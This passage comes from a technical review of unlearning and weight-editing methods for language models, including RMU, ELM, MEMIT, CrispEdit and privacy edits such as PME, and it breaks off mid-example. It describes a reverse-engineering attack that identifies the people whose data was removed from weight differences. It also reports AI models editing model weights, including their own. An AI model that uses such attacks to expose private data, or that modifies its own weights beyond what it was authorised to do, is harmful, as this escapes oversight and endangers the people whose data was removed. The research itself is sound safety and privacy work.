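An early version of the method, called CUT, used a more meaningful target. The researchers gave the original model two short prompts, one calling it a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and the other calling it an expert, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice one. They then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in the direction of this difference. In Zephyr 7B, an open model, this lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%, and MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to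 57.0%.

The random target works about as well. When Gandikota and colleagues ran RMU on the same model, biosecurity accuracy fell from 64.4% to 30.5% and MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 57.5%. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that moving the activations away from their usual values matters more than moving them towards a target that represents ignorance.

According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the random vector's coordinates are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so none of them is negative. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so the vector's direction is only partly random.

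The target's length is harder to choose. A model's activations vary in size, so a value of c that changes one activation greatly might barely move another. A variant called Adaptive RMU sets the length to a fixed multiple of the original activation's length. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that most combinations of RMU's settings either left the model unaffected or seriously harmed it. This may be why RMU did badly on the base version of Llama 3 8B in the tests by Gandikota and colleagues, where it lowered MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 40.1% and still left biosecurity accuracy at 49.4%.

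*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs activations regardless of the features they contain. The loss replaces the whole activation, so it removes grammar and harmless biology along with the hazardous details. Only the retain set limits this damage, and only for the material it covers. Li and colleagues prepared retain sets on biology and computing, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text, because text close to the hazardous topic could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. As a result, CUT preserved college biology but removed much of the model's introductory virology.

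### ELM: training towards ignorance

ELM (erasure of language memory), by Gandikota and colleagues, sets a target for the model's output instead of its activations. The model should write fluently about the erased topic, but as if it knew nothing about it. To set this target, ELM compares what the model itself would write after a prompt describing an expert with what it would write after one describing a novice.

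For each possible next token x, the target probability is

P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

where η sets the strength and the symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague phrase 0.4. After the expert prompt these become 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice prompt 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the term gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the phrase gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Scaled to add up to 1, the target gives the technical term a probability of about 0.09.

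ELM then trains the model to match these probabilities on text about the topic and to keep its original probabilities on other text. For small models, a further loss term trains the model on continuations generated from the target distribution, so that it stays fluent when it generates text. The training changes only low-rank adapters in the early layers. Each adapter is a product of two thin matrices that is added to a weight matrix. This is much like ROME's rank-one change, but the adapter has a somewhat higher rank and is learned by training.

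The table compares ELM with RMU. The last column is the perplexity that a separate model assigns to answers to questions on the erased topics, so lower numbers suggest more fluent text.

| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
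| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU erase about equally well, but ELM's text is much more fluent. On Llama, ELM erases far more, but RMU's text has lower perplexity, possibly because RMU left more of the knowledge in place. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

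ELM depends on its target more than RMU does. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target probabilities with random ones, Zephyr's biosecurity accuracy fell only to 57.9%. Without the term that protects other text, MMLU accuracy dropped to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Without the fluency term, the erasure still worked but the model wrote gibberish. That term was unnecessary for models with 32 and 70 billion weights.

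The abnormal activation sizes mentioned earlier return to normal by the middle layers in ELM models, but not in RMU models. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that ELM changes how the model looks up the topic but lets the later layers produce ordinary text, whereas RMU disturbs those layers and makes the text incoherent. However, ELM's loss doesn't require the knowledge itself to be removed, since any weights that produce a novice's answers satisfy it.

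One sample answer suggests that the ELM model still recognizes some of the erased material. Asked how two families of viruses differ in a way that matters for vaccines, it guessed vaguely, then added, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". A model that had never learned about these viruses would have no basis for that response. Knowledge of less hazardous subjects can also survive. After ELM was used to erase Harry Potter from a Llama 2 model, the model's accuracy on four-choice questions about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%. This is lower than the 51.0% after RMU, but still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

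## How precise weight edits are and what else they change

The edits described so far came with different tests, which makes it hard to tell how much harm each one does. Most of these tests measure one of five things:

- Efficacy: how often the edited model gives the intended answer to the prompts used for the edit.
- Generality: how often it still does so when the wording changes.
- Specificity: how often it answers unrelated prompts as it did before.
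- Fluency: how natural its text is, often judged by perplexity.
- General capability: how well it does on broad tests such as MMLU or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

An edit meant to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris could make it answer "Paris" to every question. Such an edit would have perfect efficacy and generality but almost no specificity. A high specificity score means little unless efficacy is also high, because an edit that changes nothing has perfect specificity.

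Real edits can fail in similar ways. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied single ROME edits to an 8-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. Its score on the edited facts rose from 3 to 36 out of 100, but its score on unrelated questions fell from 15.5 to 3. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits with each of five combinations of model and method. Three of the edited models did no better than guessing on MMLU, yet efficacy was still 100% and specificity looked normal.

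A broken model can pass because many tests only check which of two answers it gives a higher probability. Others use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct answer up to each token and checks only the model's prediction of the next one, so a model that can't finish a sentence may still score well. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) reports that MEMIT does well under teacher forcing, but that Llama 3 8B got 0.1% of answers right when it had to write them itself after 3,000 MEMIT edits.

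### Four causes of side effects

Overlap between directions, as in the ROME example, explains many side effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that edits to GPT-J disturbed other facts more often when the keys for those facts were close to the edited key. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the algebra.

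Researchers disagree about which directions are most vulnerable. Ren and colleagues divide the change along a direction by the usual size of the activations there, and argue that edits do disproportionate damage in weak directions. For example, a change of 0.05 is five times the usual size if activations along that direction are around 0.01, but only 0.5% of it if they are around 10. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, added random changes of equal size to different directions of Llama 3's MLP matrices. Changes to the strongest directions sharply reduced general ability, while changes to the weakest had little effect. These were directions in the weights, whereas Ren and colleagues measured directions in the activations. Zhang and colleagues have the better evidence, because they changed chosen directions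 and measured the effect. Ren and colleagues rely on correlations over successive edits, when distortion and performance could both get worse for other reasons.

Even when an edit targets the right component, it can affect other text, because a neuron writes the same vector whenever it fires. Changing that vector for one passage changes it for every text that activates the neuron. Some weights are used even more widely. Gemma 3, for example, uses one matrix both to look up tokens and to score them as outputs. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma et al., 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra edited this matrix to update the name of Intel's chief executive. Astra wrote in its report that the edit might also change answers about earlier chief executives.

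Edits based on unrepresentative prompts depend on accidental features of those prompts. In another test, Astra had to make the model return people's names in JSON, a structured text format. The edit worked on the practice prompts, which said "Identify this person's name". On all 64 test prompts, which asked the model to extract the name from a note, the model gave the correct name but not in JSON.

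The last cause is that the edit is too strong. When GPT-6.1 Sol tried to update the name of Canada's prime minister to Mark Carney, its first edit made the edited model repeat "Mark", and it had to weaken the edit. Sometimes the formula that computes the edit makes it far too strong. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used ROME to make a model place China in Antarctica, and the edit raised the model's perplexity 50-fold. The denominator in ROME's formula was about a thousand times below its normal range, so the weight change was about a thousand times above its normal range. The denominator seems to get this small when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt.

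### Comparing methods at equal cost

Most methods have an adjustable strength, so a result at one strength is weak evidence of which method is better. ProFS, for example, removed more toxicity from GPT-2 medium than DPO did, but also raised perplexity more. To compare them fairly, one would weaken ProFS until its perplexity matched DPO's and then compare the toxicity scores.

Plotting toxicity against perplexity at each edit strength gives a trade-off curve. One method is clearly better than another if its toxicity is lower at every level of perplexity. If the two curves cross, the choice depends on how high a perplexity the developer will accept.

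The side effects found also depend on the metric used. In one of Anand's experiments, 1,000 edits using low-rank adapters left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 62.75% but raised perplexity from 9.8 to 29.0. Comparing methods at equal MMLU accuracy would have missed this increase.

### Ripple effects

Changing one fact should often change others. If an edit gives Alice a new father, her mother should become the new father's wife, according to the simple family rule in *ChainEdit* (2025). The edited model may still name the old mother. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit ripple effects, and they also use the term for unwanted changes to nearby facts.

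Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed as a result of an edit did change, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Ren and colleagues got worse results for facts that depended on an edit. After a long series of AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored 69.5 out of 100 on the edited facts but 8.6 on questions that depended on them.

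Studies disagree about how often edits disturb nearby facts. AlphaEdit disturbed 71.2% of them in tests by Huang and colleagues, but *SUIT* (2025) gave it a perfect preservation score on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The studies used different samples and scoring rules, so the amount of damage is uncertain. *SUIT* still found that only 21% of the edits' logical consequences followed.

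Ripple effects matter for removal because a model can use related facts to reconstruct a deleted one. A model that no longer links Alice to her mother, Rose, may still encode that Alice's father is married to Rose. *RippleBench* (2025) builds tests from topics at increasing distances from the target to measure how far an edit's unwanted effects spread.

### Collapse after many edits

A developer who handles removal requests as they arrive may have to edit the same model thousands of times. The damage from these edits accumulates, and many models eventually stop working.

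| Study | Model | Method | Successive edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Reasoning model | MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes | 10 | 0% on mathematics |
| Ren and colleagues | Reasoning model | ROME | 100 | Almost 0% on mathematics |
| Anand | Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 27.5% on MMLU, near guessing |
| Anand | Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 1,000 | 60.5% on MMLU, down from 62.75% |
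| Anand | Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 1,000 | 24.3% on MMLU, near guessing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 3,000 | Almost zero on language tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 8,000 | Complete collapse on language tasks |

No single number of edits is safe for every model. AlphaEdit lasted longer than MEMIT on Llama but failed first on Qwen.

Whether facts are edited in one batch or in many rounds matters more than how many are edited. As described earlier, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of questions after MEMIT changed 10,000 facts in one batch. When Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 100 rounds, it gave the new answer to 0.1% of the same kind of question. MEMIT's formula protects ordinary text but not earlier edits, and each round starts from weights that previous rounds have already disturbed. In a similar run, the size (L2 norm) of one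 edited matrix grew from 106 to 20,947.

### Null-space and low-curvature constraints

Zhang and colleagues propose REVIVE, which filters the edits that other methods produce. Any weight matrix is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each of which reads the input along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ with strength σᵢ. REVIVE protects the strongest terms by deleting every part of an edit that reads along their vᵢ or writes along their uᵢ. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 models with REVIVE kept 86% of their general ability on average. The growing matrix in GPT-J reached a size of only 163. Llama 3's score on nearby facts still fell, from 89.7% before any edits to 62.2% with MEMIT and REVIVE together.

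CrispEdit, the method of Ikram and colleagues, limits edits by their effect on the model's loss. If Δθ is the change to the weights, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

ΔL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

where H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.00005 in the second. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts, but removes the high-curvature part of every training step.

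The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large models. CrispEdit therefore subtracts the slope's contribution from its measure of change, which gives the same formula with a closely related matrix in place of H. This matrix is too large to store for a model with billions of weights, so CrispEdit approximates each layer's part of it using two much smaller matrices.

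AlphaEdit requires a layer's output to stay the same for protected inputs. This also keeps the loss on those inputs the same, so an exact version of the constraint would allow only weight changes along which that loss has no curvature. CrispEdit also allows changes to the output that hardly affect the loss, so it can choose from more edits.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 edits to one set of facts. The two columns of edited answers differ in whether the prompt had an explicit question-and-answer layout.

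| Method | Edited answers, Q&A layout | Edited answers, plain question | MMLU | Format instructions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

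CrispEdit makes more successful edits than AlphaEdit here and does less damage. With its curvature estimates already computed, it took about four minutes, compared with over seven hours for AlphaEdit. Its advantage is less consistent on other data. On plain questions from a set of recent Wikipedia facts, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the edited answer 73.9% of the time, compared with only 28.4% for CrispEdit, although AlphaEdit again did more damage to general ability. These experiments changed facts rather than removing them, so the constraint remains untested for erasure.

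### Trade-offs among training-free methods

In April 2026, Si and colleagues published their comparison of training-free methods on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, and the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1. They measured safety, truthfulness, bias, usefulness, resistance to attacks and refusal of harmless requests. Their results show how improving one quality can harm another, though they did not test weight editing. The table gives some of the results for Mistral.

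| Method | Harmful requests refused | Truthfulness | Accuracy on bias test | Writing (out of 10) | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 48.7% | 86.7% | 8.2 | 55.6% | 9% |
| SAGE (safety prompt) | 100% | 45.4% | 61.6% | 9.1 | 26.1% | 100% |
| SEA-B (steering against bias) | 51.0% | 41.9% | 89.3% | 5.1 | 56.5% | 4% |
| ROSE (adjusts token scores) | 82.5% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 7.2 | 52.4% | 12% |

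SEA-B made Mistral less biased but also less safe and much worse at writing. On the 70-billion-weight model, it raised MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 72.2% but lowered the writing score from 8.95 to 1.81. A developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the model had improved. SAGE's refusal rates may be overstated, because Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which the model may use when SAGE asks it to discuss safety before answering. None of the eight combinations of methods they tried on Llama 2 improved all three of safety, truthfulness and bias.

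### Edits made by AI models

IWIBench, released in November 2026, measures whether AI models can make targeted weight edits that leave other abilities intact. The editing model can read and write the weights of Gemma 3 4B and run it on a limited number of prompts, but it can't use gradients. There are ten kinds of task, such as changing a fact, giving a word a new meaning or answering in French by default. The score for each attempt is

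score = r × max(0, (e − b)/(1 − b))

Here b and e are the shares of target questions that the model answers correctly before and after the edit, and r is the share of previously correct control answers that remain correct. An edit that raises accuracy on the target questions from 20% to 60% and preserves 90% of the correct control answers scores 0.9 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.45.

GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average score, 0.46. Its edits raised the number of correct target answers from 104 to 284 out of 551 and preserved 97% of the 2,288 control answers. Astra's edits preserved 99% of the control answers and brought the number of correct target answers to 251. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, preserved every control answer but scored only 0.01, because its edits achieved almost nothing. No model managed to make JSON the default format. More reasoning made little difference overall, even though GPT-6.1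 Sol used almost 13 times as many reasoning tokens at its high setting as at its low one.

In the task closest to removal, the editor must make Gemma withhold one fact, such as Italy's capital, but still answer questions about related facts. At its high setting, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on all nine target questions and preserved every control answer, while Astra succeeded on three of the nine. Sol's result is good for precision, but nine questions are very few. The task also tests only the output standard, because the edited model responds that it is withholding the fact.

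Other experiments suggest that precise edits are possible but depend on the editor. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote new capabilities into a small open model. Only 4 of the 45 additions had measurable side effects, though some worked less well when the wording changed. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues had Qwen models edit themselves. The 9-billion-weight model reduced its own mathematics accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion-weight model improved by 6.6 points in its best session, but it had the safeguard of receiving each edit's results on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit it. It withdrew in five of its first eight sessions with this check.

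### What standard tests miss

*A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shows that measuring an edit's intended benefit can miss its other effects.

The usual tests can miss even accidental damage. Anand examined whether editing 1,000 facts changes how a model handles documents about other facts. When a retrieved document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model has to follow one or the other. The low-rank edits that left MMLU accuracy unchanged made Qwen's confidence a much poorer guide to whether it had chosen correctly. To check whether general damage could explain this, Anand also added random noise to the weights. Noise that cut MMLU accuracy to 37% harmed these judgements less than MEMIT did, although MEMIT left accuracy at 60.5%.

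The model then answered questions using retrieved documents, some of them outdated or deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the low-rank edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT. Every question came with conflicting documents, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

Tool use could break before scores on a multiple-choice test drop noticeably, because a tool call must follow an exact format. After Ikram and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 3,000 false facts without any constraint, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by only two points. But its score for following format instructions fell from 69.3% to 22.7%, and its GSM8K score fell from 73.5% to 18.0%.

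A small increase in a model's error rate matters more in long conversations. Suppose an edit raises the chance of a serious mistake from 0.1% to 0.2% per token. The chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a serious mistake then falls from 37% to 14%, but a test with one-word answers would hardly detect the change.

If a developer estimates the protected keys from English text, the constraint may not cover keys that appear only in other languages, such as Turkish or Thai. An edit could then damage the model's performance in those languages, and English tests would not reveal it.

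An edit can destroy a rare ability without noticeably changing a model's average score. Ikram and colleagues used 200 questions for each general test. If an edit destroyed an ability needed for 1% of such questions, the expected score would drop by at most one percentage point, while the sampling error at 70% accuracy is about three points. A developer who needs the model to read old legal documents or write in an uncommon programming language has to test those abilities separately.

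## Removing sensitive data

A developer who wants to remove someone's phone number from a model has to decide which prompts should stop producing it. The model may produce the number when it continues a passage from its training data, such as an email signature, or when it answers a question about that person that never appeared in training. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) introduced this distinction, calling the first case memorisation and the second association. It found that models leaked personal data through memorisation but were poor at linking data to its owner.

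*Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of leak in GPT-J, using 3,333 email addresses and 4,503 phone numbers from the model's public training text. Given the 200 tokens before each item, the model wrote 537 of the addresses and 161 of the numbers. Given only the owner's name in a short template, it wrote between 2 and 68 addresses, depending on the template, and no phone numbers. Even the 68 may overstate association, because that template copied the header of a quoted email, a common string in the training data, and because a model can sometimes guess an address from its owner's name.

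Association is still a risk. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model with 20 billion weights correctly predicted about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers.

### Why an edit can stop one leak and miss the other

ROME and MEMIT take their key from the last token of the subject's name. When a model continues an email signature, the last token before the phone number may be "Tel:", and the key there depends on the whole passage. Changing the output for the name's key changes the output for the key at "Tel:" only to the extent that the two keys overlap.

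GRACE, which Ruzzetti and colleagues used for comparison, made only a narrow correction. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds an adaptor that replaces one layer's output when it detects a stored prompt. Given the same 200-token prompts that the researchers had used to set up GRACE, GPT-J leaked 7 email addresses instead of 537. Given only the last 50 tokens of those passages, it leaked 313 instead of 353. The name templates extracted as many addresses as before.

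*Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing* (2024) breaks the association between a person and their data by substituting masked information of the same kind. This edit can also stop the model from reproducing a memorised passage that includes the person's name, but it may be less effective when the passage identifies them in some other way.

### DEPN: switching off privacy neurons

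An early attempt to edit private data out of a model looked for the neurons responsible. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, trained BERT on emails from the energy company Enron until it had memorised some of their contents. They then scored each MLP neuron by its effect on the probability P of the private text. If the neuron's normal activation is β, the score is

(β/m) Σⱼ ∂P/∂a, measured at a = jβ/m for j = 1, …, m

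DEPN scores a neuron by raising its activation from zero to its usual level, β, in m = 20 steps and adding up the slopes of P. The total approximates how much P rises over that range. For a batch of private texts, DEPN finds the highest-scoring neurons for each text, then sets the neurons selected most often to zero.

Wu and colleagues measured leakage of phone numbers by exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the true one)

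The exposure is 10 if the model ranks the true number first among 1,024 possibilities, and 5 if it ranks the number 32nd. Each one-point drop in exposure doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs.

For 20 phone numbers, switching off 200 neurons lowered the average exposure from 15.7 to 9.8, so an attacker would typically need about 60 times as many guesses. Perplexity on other Enron emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. But a BERT model that wasn't trained on the emails had an exposure of 1.6, so the edited model still contained a lot of information about the numbers. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence, lowered exposure to 3.1 but raised perplexity to 5.43.

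The choice of neurons explains only part of the effect. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons achieved about half the reduction, with no measurable rise in perplexity. Wu and colleagues also tested names, but they report scores above 1, which their formula doesn't allow, so those results are hard to interpret.

The edit's effect depended on the prompt's wording. The private numbers all followed "Contact me at" in the training data, and with that prompt exposure fell from 12.5 to 9.8. With "My phone number is", it fell by only 0.45, from 13.4 to 13.0. Wu and colleagues count this as robustness because exposure fell for every prompt, but with the second prompt it would take only about a third more guesses to find a number than before the edit.

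DEPN also scaled badly. With 1,000 phone numbers, switching off 2,000 neurons lowered exposure from 8.3 to 8.0 and raised perplexity to 3.81.

### REVS: demoting the tokens

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) changes only how strongly neurons promote the tokens of the sensitive string, rather than switching the neurons off. It is the earlier, related method that Hakimi and colleagues compared with output vector editing.

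REVS targets the two rarest tokens of each string, because an attacker needs all the tokens to reconstruct it. For each of these tokens, it picks the layers whose MLP output ranks the token highly. Within a layer, it takes the neurons that fire most strongly on the prompt and starts with those whose output vectors most promote the token. It then edits each neuron's vector n in a loop:

1. Multiply n by the unembedding U to get a score for every token.
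2. Replace the target token's score with a low one, starting at −10.
3. Convert the scores back into a vector with the pseudoinverse of U, the closest thing to an inverse that U has.
4. Check the token's new rank, and adjust the low score if the rank is too high or too low.

The loop is necessary because step 3, like output vector editing, can't reproduce the requested scores exactly. In Llama 3 8B, the target rank for the token was about 105,000 out of 128,256. REVS keeps editing neurons until the token ranks low enough in the layer's whole output, or until it has edited a set maximum number of neurons, which was 45 per layer for email addresses.

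Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on email addresses and URLs that Llama 3 8B had already memorised, and on invented social security numbers that they trained it to memorise. Each string's efficacy score is the higher of its two tokens' scores, where a token's score is its rank divided by 100, up to a maximum of 1. If the tokens rank 30th and 250th, the string scores 1, because an attacker who tries the top 100 tokens at each position would still miss the second token. The table also gives the share of other memorised strings that the model could still reproduce exactly.

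| Data | Efficacy | Other strings kept | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 98.9% | 82.2% | 61.05% → 60.87% | 47.83% → 44.20% |
| Email addresses | 59.7% | 65.7% | 62.17% → 61.77% | 47.99% → 47.46% |
| URLs | 78.2% | 30.9% | 62.17% → 62.31% | 47.99% → 47.76% |

REVS had a better overall balance than six rival methods on all three datasets. For email addresses, the rival with the highest efficacy reached 69.8% but kept only 20.2% of the addresses it was not meant to remove. MEMIT reached 63.6% and kept 24.8%.

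The method looks better on invented social security numbers than on real data. Removing 50 email addresses also removed about a third of the others from the model, and removing 50 URLs also removed more than two-thirds of the others. The MMLU scores do not reflect these losses. Losing other private addresses may do no harm, but the same imprecision could affect contact details that the model should know. Ashuach and colleagues show the edited model still giving public addresses, such as the one for Microsoft's customer support, but these are a few selected examples.

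The edited model often replaces the deleted address with a plausible alternative, sometimes at a different organisation. Ashuach and colleagues consider this a good result because the text stays coherent, but the made-up address may belong to a real person.

### Private Memorization Editing: using the passage as the key

Private Memorization Editing (PME), by Ruzzetti and colleagues, directly targets the memorised string. It takes the 200 tokens that precede the private item in the training data and uses the vector at the last one as the key. The new value is meant to make the model write a placeholder of the same type, such as "mail@domain.com" or "phone_number".

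PME first searches for a change to the model's final activation vector that makes the dummy likely. Call the result x\*. It then divides the work among the layers in proportion to their part in writing the original item. Let x be the original final vector and sₗ the sum of the MLP outputs up to layer l. The layer's weight is

pₗ = (sₗ·x)/|x|²

and its share wₗ is pₗ divided by the total over all the edited layers. If three layers had weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, their shares would be 10%, 30% and 60%. Each layer's new value is wₗx\*, and PME computes the weight changes with MEMIT's formula. Because sₗ is a running total, later layers tend to get larger shares.

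This avoids using causal tracing to choose a few layers. The shares seem to matter, because giving every layer the same large share made the edited model's ordinary text differ more from the original model's.

The table shows how many private items GPT-J leaked before and after separate edits for each type of data. The MEMIT edits used the nearest person's name in the passage as the subject.

| Data and prompt | Before | After PME | After MEMIT |
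|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, 50 tokens of training text | 353 | 1 | 1 |
| Email addresses, 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Email addresses, most successful name template | 68 | 0 | 1 |
| Phone numbers, 50 tokens | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Phone numbers, 200 tokens | 161 | 5 | 1 |
| URLs, 50 tokens | 112 | 2 | 39 |
| URLs, 200 tokens | 168 | 2 | 16 |

For email addresses and phone numbers, an edit keyed to the name worked about as well as one keyed to the passage. The two differed on URLs, which often have no obvious owner nearby. PME also stopped almost all leaks through name templates, although its edits never used those templates. There were few such leaks to begin with, so this is weak evidence that PME breaks associations in general.

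Ruzzetti and colleagues then edited the model to remove all three types of data at once. Across the three prompt lengths they tried, 2,179 extractions succeeded before the edit, 5 after PME and 20 after MEMIT. (Their summary gives 2,655 for the total before the edit, apparently because it counts one figure twice.)

The edits hardly changed GPT-J's general ability. Its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests stayed the same to two decimal places, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 10.88 to 10.89. On one test of predicting a passage's last word, its perplexity rose from 5.96 to 6.48. The researchers also checked whether removing some items made the model reveal others. The edited model wrote a few dozen addresses, numbers and URLs that it hadn't written before, but none was correct, whereas up to four of the new items were correct after editing with MEMIT.

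These are the best leakage figures of the three methods, but the tests differ too much to rank the methods directly. Ruzzetti and colleagues tested PME by generating only the most likely continuation of each prompt, so an attacker who samples many continuations could find items that their test counts as removed. By contrast, REVS's efficacy score would count an item as partly exposed if both its target tokens remained among the top 100, even if the model never wrote it. PME also needs the original training passage, which the model's developer has but an outside user usually doesn't.

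### How an edit can reveal what it removed

An edit may leave a trace of its target in the weights even if the edited model never mentions that target. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun et al., ICML 2026) shows this for locate-then-edit methods. Someone who has the weights from before and after the edit can use the difference between them to identify the people whose data the developer removed.

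The reason is easiest to see in ROME's formula:

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying by C on the right cancels C⁻¹ and leaves r kᵀ divided by a number, so every row of ΔW·C is a multiple of k, the edited subject's key. The earlier example had k = (1, 1), r = (−1, −1) and C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], which gives

ΔW = [[−0.2, −0.8], [−0.2, −0.8]]

ΔW·C = [[−0.8, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.8]]

The rows of ΔW point in a distorted direction, but the rows of ΔW·C point along the key.

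With MEMIT, several keys mix together. A standard identity for matrix inverses turns its formula into

ΔW = R(I + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹

so that

ΔW·C₀ = [R(I + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹]K₁ᵀ

Each row of ΔW·C₀ is a weighted sum of the edited keys (the rows of K₁ᵀ), whatever the numbers in the square bracket. The row space of ΔW·C₀ (all weighted sums of its rows) therefore lies in the span of those keys. An edited subject's key lies in that span, while an unrelated subject's key mostly points elsewhere. AlphaEdit's projection removes part of each key, but what remains is enough to tell subjects apart.

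Keys also depend much more on the subject than on the rest of the sentence. Sun and colleagues put the names of ten well-known people into ten different sentences and found that each person's keys were very similar across all ten. The wording of the edited prompt therefore doesn't protect the subject.

An attacker can use the weight change to identify the people who wanted something removed, then get the deleted answers from the original model. The weight change doesn't contain those answers, but without it the attacker wouldn't know whom to ask about, because the original model contains information about so many people.

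Sun and colleagues tested whether they could recover edited data from GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits. They recovered between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects after MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and every subject after single ROME edits. For batches of 100 MEMIT edits, they recovered between 42% and 81% of the original answers within 20 guesses, depending on the model and the set of facts. The first guess was right for 7% to 35% of these answers.

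These results require the attacker to have both versions of the weights, know which editing method and settings the developer used, and have lists of candidate subjects and prompts that include the true ones. An attacker can get both versions whenever a developer releases a model's weights and later releases an edited version. The lists can be long, since increasing the candidate subjects from 2,000 to 10 million lowered recovery by at most three percentage points. The attacker doesn't need the developer's exact C₀, because an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well for MEMIT.

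Keeping the weights private helps but isn't a complete defence. When Sun and colleagues compared only the two models' output probabilities, they still identified 43% to 96% of the subjects in batches of 100. The edited facts came from standard public test sets, so the results show what is mathematically possible but not how often an attack would expose a private person's data. An obscure person would be harder to include in a candidate list.

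The same reasoning probably applies to other edits in this section. PME uses MEMIT's formula, so its weight changes also lie in the span of its keys. Those keys come from the ends of passages, so an attacker would presumably need candidate passages instead of names. REVS moves each neuron's vector in a direction that depends on the token it demotes, so the change may reveal the token. Sun and colleagues tested neither method.

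### Subspace camouflage and its cost

The defence that Sun and colleagues propose, subspace camouflage, mixes the true keys with keys of unrelated real subjects, or decoys. For a single edit, let k̃ be the true key plus a multiple of a decoy's key. The new weight change is

ΔW′ = r k̃ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k)

The output for the true key k is the same as before, because the fraction still equals 1. But the rows of ΔW′·C now point along k̃ instead of k.

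In the example, take (1, −1) as the decoy and add it to k to get k̃ = (2, 0). Then

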